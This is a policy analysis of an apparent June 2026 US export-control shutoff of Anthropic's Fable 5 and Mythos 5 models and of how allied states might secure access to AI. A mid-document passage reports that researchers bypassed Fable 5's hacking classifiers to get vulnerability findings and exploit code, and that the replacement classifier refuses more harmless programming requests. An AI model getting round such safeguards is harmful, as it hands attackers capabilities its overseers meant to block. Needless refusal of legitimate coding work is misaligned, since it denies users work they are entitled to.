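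In both versions Khan lost his account, and neither supports the popular claim that Microsoft shut down the whole court. They differ on who made the decision, which Microsoft's wording leaves open. Even in Microsoft's version, an American sanctions order cut off an official of an international court from his correspondence. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

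### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's promises to Europe

Europeans often bring up the CLOUD Act of 2018 in this debate, although it gives nobody the power to cut off a service. The Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to comply with a valid American order for data in its possession, custody or control, even if it stores the data abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails kept in Ireland. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, and a provider can challenge an order in court on limited grounds.

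American courts can therefore demand data stored in Frankfurt if an American company can retrieve it. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt the data they store, so customers are better protected if only they hold the keys. Encryption helps less with AI, because a model normally has to process a question in readable form to answer it.

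In Farrell and Newman's terms, the CLOUD Act creates a panopticon, while sanctions and export controls create chokepoints. Microsoft addressed the danger of chokepoints in April 2025 with a set of European commitments. It promised to contest any government's order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it had to suspend those operations.

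Under the promise, Microsoft would contest an order in court, which might delay it, but Microsoft would still have to obey if the courts upheld the order. The promise also covers only orders to Microsoft. The June 2026 order went to Anthropic, so customers who used Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud lost access along with everyone else.

### June 2026, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix security flaws.

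At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models available. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

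A rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The rule covered a Canadian in Toronto, but also a Canadian on a temporary visa in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing address, but neither establishes citizenship. Even an accurate check might not have been enough. If Fable 5 had 50 million foreign users and a check caught 99.9% of them, 50,000 would still get through, and each could put the company in breach.

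On Saturday an American official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government's reason emerged on Monday 15 June. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, while G7 leaders were discussing access for "trusted partners".

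On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order.

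Lutnick sent a second letter on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes an annex listing organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

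The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including partners abroad, according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

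Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about eighteen days. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored it for approved American organisations but was still discussing with the government how to extend access to partners abroad.

### The alleged safeguard bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort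 when it refused.

Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. When it later tested the findings on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

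These results suggest that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic also didn't mention the exploit code in its first statement, though it did in its account of 30 June. The government has published no evidence that the bypass unlocked the dangerous abilities of Mythos 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

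Anthropic got its models back by making concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company also offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Center for Data Innovation analysts objected that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government. They also feared that companies would share less about their models' weaknesses if openness could lead to a recall.

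### An "is-informed" letter and a running service

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which is quicker than the usual process under American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally lists the items that need a licence in public regulations. An is-informed letter instead notifies a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

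The letter rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about such users, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require licences for foreign people and organisations in every country.

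It is also unclear whether export law covers a running service. The law traditionally concerns handing over a machine, a blueprint or source code. A Fable 5 customer sends questions to a data centre and gets answers back, but never receives the model's weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The remote access bill that the House passed in January 2026 raises the same doubt about this order as about the November rule on rented chips.

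The government could counter that access can leak part of the technology, because a rival company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to compiled programs, which the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking some answers, but to block them all, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones.

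Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public and found the legal basis plausible on its face. The lawyers who analysed the letter's text were more doubtful, but Anthropic had already complied. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, leaving a judge little to strike down. A foreign government therefore can't count on American courts to protect its access, because even a strong lawsuit would probably outlast a shutoff like this one.

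A country that relies on American AI can't easily predict the next order either. Hoefer distinguishes two principles officials might follow. They could control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which would keep orders rare. Or they could control any model that has a dangerous ability, which could cover nearly every frontier model. A government that waits for proof of new danger may act too late, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. But controlling what is already widely available hurts American companies and allies while doing little to limit an adversary. Anthropic's defence relies on the first principle, while the US government has not said which it followed.

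### Documented losses

Nobody has published a reliable total of the damage. The clearest claim comes from Legion's lawsuit, which MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises. Legion, which is seeking relief, alleges that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that had built the models into their daily operations stopped mid-task, and that their usual plans for supplier failure did not cover a withdrawal required by law.

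The models had been out for only three days, so customers had had little time to come to depend on them. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening, although Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that some would first have to check their rules on data and testing. Organisations that used Mythos for cyber defence, including Australian agencies, probably lost more, because no freely available model matched it. No government has published an account of what its defenders could not do in those weeks.

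### Cut off at will, or an improvised response

Many people outside the United States took the shutoff as proof that Washington can cut off its allies whenever it likes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* draws the same conclusion and expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI instead. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Washington does have this power over closed models. The Commerce Department gave no notice and made no exception for allies, and its order took effect within hours despite a doubtful legal basis.

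Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown. He describes the order as a hurried response to an alleged bypass, made with the only tool officials had. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without making America's most profitable companies shut down their services.

The events of June support Reiners on motive. In March 2025 Washington openly wanted something from Ukraine, but no public document from June 2026 contains a demand on a foreign government. The order also cut off American users, and Commerce lifted it after Anthropic changed a classifier, not after an ally made a concession. If officials were pressuring anyone, it was Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new controls. The government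 reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hostility to the company is therefore a possible motive, although the Amazon report had also given officials a security reason to act.

An innocent motive is only partly reassuring, because the risk of failure through haste lowers the probability p in the delegation rule as much as the risk of malice does. But the motive still matters when a customer is deciding how to respond. A government that is being coerced must consider what it might have to concede, while one dealing with a hasty decision mostly needs to get through a few weeks.

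The decisions officials made once they had had time to think are better evidence of how they rank allies than the order of 12 June. On 26 June they restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. When Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital official, visited Washington around then to sign a declaration on supply chains, he mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to chips and models. Reiners reports that he got none. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC's sources said in July that the administration now decided which organisations could use the companies' restricted models, while the White House called participation voluntary. Allies came second each time, including in the September request to delay Britain's testing, but the United States didn't try to extract a concession from them.

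One episode is weak evidence of how often this will happen. If shutoffs occur at random and at a steady rate, one in the three years to June 2026 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from less than one a century to nearly two a year. A second shutoff would be more informative, particularly if it came with a demand or exempted allies from the start.

### Running models at home

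A state that wants protection from the next shutoff can run models on its own machines, which costs far less than developing frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that serving government and critical infrastructure this way costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more, and employing enough specialists to test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year.

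A rough calculation shows that these figures are plausible. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require eighteen of them. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the weights and leave some memory for processing requests. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster implies $30,000–50,000 per installed chip, or about $0.7–1.2 million for the three servers. A government that needed a hundred copies to serve all its staff would pay about $70–120 million, before electricity and salaries.

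Training a frontier model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may cost $1–3 billion by late 2027. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. After two years, a latecomer could match an old model with an eighth of the original computing, but if costs kept growing at the same rate, a frontier training run would be about twelve times as expensive. A determined state can therefore keep producing models that are a year or two behind, though catching up gets harder.

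An older or weaker model is good enough for much of the work. In cyber defence, for instance, it can sort records of network activity, review code and help decide which flaws to fix first. It is less adequate against attackers who use the newest models, since even Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests.

Open-weight models also carry a political risk in the United States. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and how people use it, instead of limits on publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and were arguing the opposite to officials that same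 week. Both sell closed models that compete with open ones, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

A state can reduce this risk by downloading the weights while that is legal and keeping enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a website or cloud service to keep offering the model. Its ministries should also practise switching to the state's own copy, since an untested fallback may fail.

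### Second suppliers and shared data centres

A contract with a second supplier is the easiest fallback to arrange, but its value depends on which country's laws that supplier has to obey. Suppose two American companies each have an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, and there is a 3% chance of a government order that stops both. The chance of losing all service is then about 7.9% with one supplier and about 3.2% with two, and adding more American suppliers could not bring it below 3%. In June 2026 a second American supplier would have helped, because the order named only Anthropic's models. But two weeks later OpenAI's newest model was also available only to approved partners.

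A European supplier would be less exposed to such orders, but the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China, according to the Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the index in April 2026. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that countries building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly move their dependence to another part of the American supply chain. The UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of the disclosed spending.

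The 70% figure doesn't show how much control the partners have. Partners include both companies that sell a government chips and leave and companies that run its data centre every day, but only the second kind can stop the service overnight. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that technology companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models, and so get to define what "sovereign" means. They compare these deals with the concessions through which American and British oil companies controlled production in the Middle East. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because the oil companies extracted a resource and the AI companies say they are supplying one. It still gives buyers a reason to ask who could keep the system running if the foreign company left.

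Countries can also share the cost of large data centres. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. A cluster of that size costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts. Five gigafactories would have about half a million chips in total, slightly fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count at Colossus 2, a single American site. They could run open-weight models for many governments, but the chips would be imported, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as its American competitors. Member countries would also have to agree in advance whose work gets priority in a crisis, since they would probably all need the machines at once.

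| Fallback | Approximate cost | Use in a shutoff like that of June 2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Mainly contracts, testing and the work of switching | Good, since other models kept running | The same government can restrict both |
| Open-weight model on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Good for most work, weaker for advanced cyber defence | Imported chips, and newer versions from abroad |
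| Shared regional data centre | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Good if it is already running suitable models | Imported chips and the other members' consent |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions per model, rising to $1–3 billion by late 2027 | Full replacement, if the state can keep up | Imported chips and scarce specialists |

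## Treaties, declarations and joint projects meant to make promises hold, 2025–2026

After the June 2026 shutoff, US allies wanted promises of access that Washington would find hard to break. The declarations they have signed since contain almost nothing enforceable. A few small states have treaties that protect data they keep abroad, and researchers have proposed that allies build frontier models together, which would bind governments more tightly than either the declarations or the treaties.

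### The trusted-partner talks at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. Around the opening dinner, several delegations discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomat as saying the partners could be countries or companies.

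If the US government approves a country, that country's government can decide which of its hospitals and banks get the model first. If it approves individual companies instead, American officials make that decision, and the foreign government may have no say.

On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AI companies from the other G7 countries and India joined the leaders for a working session. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said afterwards that he expected progress on access within weeks, but the leaders made no written promise about it. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), they agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models, and to exchange more information through the group's existing committee of cyber experts.

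The Commerce Department lifted the June controls for everyone two weeks later, so the exemption was no longer urgent. But Reiners judged in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. A list of trusted partners would also have given Washington new leverage, because it could threaten to remove countries from the list.

### Pax Silica and its promise of access

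Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure other countries.

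The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* mostly "affirm", "recognize", "believe" or "seek". They come closest to promising supply when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration elsewhere lists frontier models, compute and semiconductors as parts of the supply chain, so that sentence covers what dependent states worry about most.

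However, a government that endeavours to provide access and fails has still kept its promise. The signatories did not define a trusted partner or state that every signatory is one. They also set no duration, no procedure for leaving and no way to settle disputes. A public promise can tie a leader's hands in Fearon's sense only if voters and allies can tell when the leader has broken it, and with this wording they mostly can't.

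The European Union joined Pax Silica in late June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. France had held up the decision, and Reiners reports that France gave way after it got informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips, for instance on the Dutch company ASML's machines.

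Europe therefore got some assurance about its freedom to export, but not even an informal guarantee of the access it had sought to American chips and models. The export assurance is as informal as the Hyde Park note and may not outlast the people who gave it.

A country can sign the declaration and still oppose US export controls, as the Netherlands did. The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed it in Washington on 23 June. That same week, his government was lobbying there against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

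Spending would be better evidence of American commitment than wording. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project showed total funding of $0. That figure may be a clerical matter, but the promised money does not become a sunk cost until the department spends it.

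### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members of Pax Silica signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. In the version reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they "declare our common understanding" of the need to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks.

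Access gets less attention here than in the first declaration. The signatories mention it only in the preamble, where they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". They neither withdrew nor strengthened the earlier promise to "endeavor", although the shutoff five months before had shown why their partners cared about it.

They also stress the need to address "economic coercion", without specifying whose. A dependent state could argue that this covers an American threat to switch off a model, but it would have no forum to hear its case.

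The signatories resolved to set up working groups and have proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure ports and hubs, and security and resilience. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. No group's stated subject is continuity of supply between members, although the security and resilience group could take it up.

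According to Anews, Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. No announcement of their signing seems to have appeared by early December. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported the resistance three days before the ceremony. Brussels had reservations about the vague definitions, the effect on its freedom to regulate, and the term "superintelligence", according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*, an Italian analysis. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, and a footnote to the declaration acknowledges that some participants do the same.

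A more serious objection than the vocabulary comes from Key4biz, which warns that if the signatories define sensitive technology broadly and work out the rules later, European governments could end up enforcing restrictions that suit Washington without any guarantee of technology or investment in return. The declaration is a political statement with no legal force, so governments could refuse, but one that has sat in the working groups for a year may find it awkward to do so.

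### The Paris Declaration and the choice of verbs

A declaration signed in Paris on 9 November shows that governments can use firmer language. Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed it, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States did not sign. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format, and the developers "commit to disclose" what their models can do and what risks they know of. An outsider could check in a year whether they had kept each commitment.

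The same signatories are much more cautious about warning each other of serious incidents. They "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

| Text | Who signed | Closest thing to a promise | Term, exit and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 talks on trusted partners, June 2026 | Nobody | No agreed text on access | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 governments at first, 25 by August 2026 | "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | None stated |
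| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 governments | "Resolved to establish working groups" | None stated |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" | None stated |

One advantage of the Paris text is that the companies holding the models signed it themselves. But they promised only information, and an American order can still cut off access to the models. The developers also committed to keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. This is a sensible precaution against a model that misbehaves, but it also shows every foreign customer that the developers can turn the service off.

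### Washington's case, and the alternatives to it

Helberg has argued against digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the technology it depends on. Reiners describes a State Department blog post in which Helberg called Europe's ambitions backward and counterproductive. His position has a reasonable economic basis, since a leading AI chip needs American designs, Dutch machines, Japanese materials and a Taiwanese factory, and no country could make one alone without paying far more for a worse product. The San Francisco signatories accordingly want resilience through "diversified and trusted supply chains" shared among partners.

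That is a good argument against every country building everything, but a much weaker one for relying on a single supplier that refuses to promise access. Reiners complains that Helberg did not discuss why Europeans want sovereignty. The administration applied the same logic to China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chip sales partly because it feared that a customer it cut off would turn to Huawei. A guarantee of access would be an easy way to keep European customers too, although it would limit Washington's freedom to act as quickly as it did in June.

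Europeans have meanwhile begun to spend on alternatives. In December 2026 eight large companies, including ASML, Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, pledged in Paris to work together on AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. The French presidency, itself a sponsor, forecast that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–35. A further 80 firms presented about thirty projects together worth a little over €3 billion, about the price of one cluster of 100,000 chips.

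In October 2026 the European Union and Canada were preparing to announce a broad partnership, which Reiners interprets as an attempt to strengthen their bargaining power and find alternatives to American AI. Canada stands to gain more bargaining power than the EU, because its economy is only about a tenth the size. The two could buy computing power together and give more work to their own AI developers, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. But neither the EU nor Canada makes leading AI chips, so both would still depend on Nvidia.

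China has set up its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and launched in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. It had 37 members by November 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

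The membership figures show that many countries want an alternative, but they are poor evidence of what China would do for members. Any country can download Chinese open-weight models without joining. A promise to keep publishing new ones would be worth more than membership in the Shanghai body, but China has an obvious interest in staying free to decide whether to publish them.

Many governments are avoiding a choice between the two groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, the leaders of Australia and Singapore met their Chinese counterparts and continued their own AI talks with Beijing. A government that treats membership in both groups as insurance will probably not sacrifice much for either.

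### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre abroad whose contents stay, by treaty, under the owner state's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two governments signed in June 2017. Some of Estonia's most important public records, such as those on land ownership and population, exist only in digital form, and a cyberattack or a Russian invasion could destroy the machines that hold them. Luxembourg hosts secure backup copies.

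Estonia and Luxembourg needed a special agreement because the ordinary law on embassies, the Vienna Convention of 1961, was written for diplomats and paper files, and it was doubtful whether it covered a server room several kilometres from the ambassador's office. The agreement makes the Estonian rooms inviolable. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter, and they may not search the rooms or seize what is inside. A creditor with a Luxembourg court order cannot have the servers taken to pay a debt.

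If Luxembourg broke these rules, Estonia could point to a clear breach of a treaty, which no signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration could do. Estonia could not send police to enforce the treaty, but Luxembourg has a strong interest in keeping its word because it has made a business of hosting other people's data and has since agreed to host Monaco's too.

The protection lasts only as long as the agreement, so the terms for ending the agreement deserve as much attention as the immunity. After a host gives notice, the owner has to copy everything elsewhere and wipe the machines. Estonia could do this fairly easily, because its originals are at home and the copies would fit on ordinary servers. A state that ran its everyday AI services only in the host country would first have to find replacement chips, which can take many months. A notice period long enough for moving backups could therefore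 be much too short for a state in that position.

Saudi Arabia has tried to turn the idea into an export industry. Its draft law, published in April 2025, would create several kinds of data centre under foreign law. In the most protected kind, a foreign government would have the building to itself. In others, a company would run the centre and foreign law would cover the customers' data. The World Economic Forum followed in 2026 with an international framework for digital embassies. Supporters hope these arrangements will let countries without the electricity or money for large data centres use AI hosted abroad without giving up legal control.

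### When the chips come from a third country

A treaty binds only the states that sign it. A small country might keep its government's AI systems in a digital embassy abroad, on Nvidia chips that an American cloud company operates. The host country has promised not to touch the systems, but the United States has made no such promise. It could order the company to stop serving the small country, refuse licences for replacement chips, or demand data from the company under the CLOUD Act. The host could not prevent any of this, even if it kept its own promise.

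A rough calculation shows how much the immunity helps. It assumes three independent risks in a given year: a 3% chance that the host interferes, a 3% chance that the supplier state does, and a 1% chance that a war or disaster destroys the site. Together they give about a 6.9% chance of losing the service. A treaty that cuts the first risk to 0.5% usefully reduces the total to about 4.5%, but the remaining risk comes almost entirely from parties that never signed the treaty and from events that no treaty controls. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 would have done the same damage to a building with diplomatic status.

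The owner can reduce the supplier's power by having its own staff run an open-weight model on machines it has bought outright. Software updates would still be a problem, because the owner must either leave known flaws unfixed or let the supplier change the system. The best legal remedy would be for the supplier's government to sign the agreement too, promising to keep licensing spare parts and security updates for, say, five years after any dispute began. No government has published such an agreement for AI.

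The same kind of treaty could protect a supplier. If it made server rooms on the planned campus in Abu Dhabi inviolable, an American company would have a legal claim against an Emirati search, but little protection against secret theft.

### Two designs for building AI together

In the Oxford blueprint cited at the start, Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to develop advanced AI jointly so that they don't have to rent all of it. In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for governing frontier AI, the British researcher Haydn Belfield instead proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies in which allies would carry out frontier training runs together. He argues that it would be more legitimate, more secure and harder to misuse than a project run by one company or one state.

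Belfield pairs this with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Unlike under the three tiers of January 2025, a country would know what it had to do to qualify. But exporters would still control the supply of chips, and a country that lost its certificate might suspect political motives. Countries without chip factories could find the agreement as unfair as Argentina and Brazil once found the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China, which makes its own chips, would have less reason than others to join.

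Ownership is the easier part of a joint laboratory. Ten members could split the cost of a $2 billion training run at $200 million each, which most middle powers could afford. They would have to decide whether to hold equal shares, as the owners of Urenco did, or shares in proportion to what they paid. Equal shares reassure small members, while proportional shares make it easier to persuade a large member to pay for the next run.

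Voting rules involve a sharper trade-off, between getting decisions made and protecting each member's access. If each of ten members is 95% likely to support a sensible proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all ten support it is only about 60%. If eight votes are enough, it rises to about 99%. A laboratory would struggle to keep up with American companies if it lost four sensible proposals in ten. But if eight votes are enough, eight members could also vote to cut off the other two, so a member that joined to avoid relying on one unreliable supplier would still depend on decisions made by others. The obvious compromise is to let a majority decide on hiring, budgets and research, and to require every member's consent before the project restricts a member's access or passes the model to an outsider.

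Who holds the weights matters more than any vote. A member that stores the only copy can lock out the rest. Giving every member a copy prevents this, but a thief then needs only the least secure one. As a compromise, the project can encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among five members so that any three can unlock them. If each member has a 10% chance of being unwilling or unable to help, the chance that fewer than three remain is less than 1%. A thief with a 10% chance of stealing each member's part also has less than a 1% chance of getting the three needed. This protects only stored copies. To answer questions, a data centre normally has to hold the unlocked weights in its machines, and the host state could try to take them.

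Withdrawal is awkward because a departing member can return equipment, but its scientists can't unlearn what they know. The Almelo treaty therefore kept its secrecy rules in force after a partner left. An AI project could also let a departing member keep running the latest model it had helped to pay for, without later versions. Members would then lose less by leaving and have less to fear from threats of expulsion.

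Both designs have important weaknesses. A laboratory of middle powers would run on American-designed chips, so Washington could slow it by withholding licences. It would also have to recruit scientists whom American companies pay very well, and keep secrets across ten governments. Belfield's partnership would have fewer problems with chips and talent, but Congress could cut off a junior partner as it cut off Britain in 1946. An ally joining today would therefore want the promise written into an American statute or a ratified treaty, and part of the computing power located outside the United States.

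### Retaliation as a substitute for promises

A state that can't get a reliable promise may still be safe if its partner depends on it in turn. Suppose that a supplier would gain B by cutting off a partner, and that the partner could retaliate at a cost of R to the supplier. If the supplier puts the probability of retaliation at q, it should hold back when

qR > B.

Retaliation hurts the partner too. Call that cost C, and let L be what the partner is losing from the cut-off. If there is a chance r that retaliation would end the cut-off, the partner gains by going ahead only when

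rL > C.

With L = 40 and C = 10, retaliation is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of working. If C rises to 30, the chance must be above 75%. A state may retaliate at lower odds to protect its reputation, but in general the most believable threats are those it can carry out with little harm to itself and that hurt the other side quickly.

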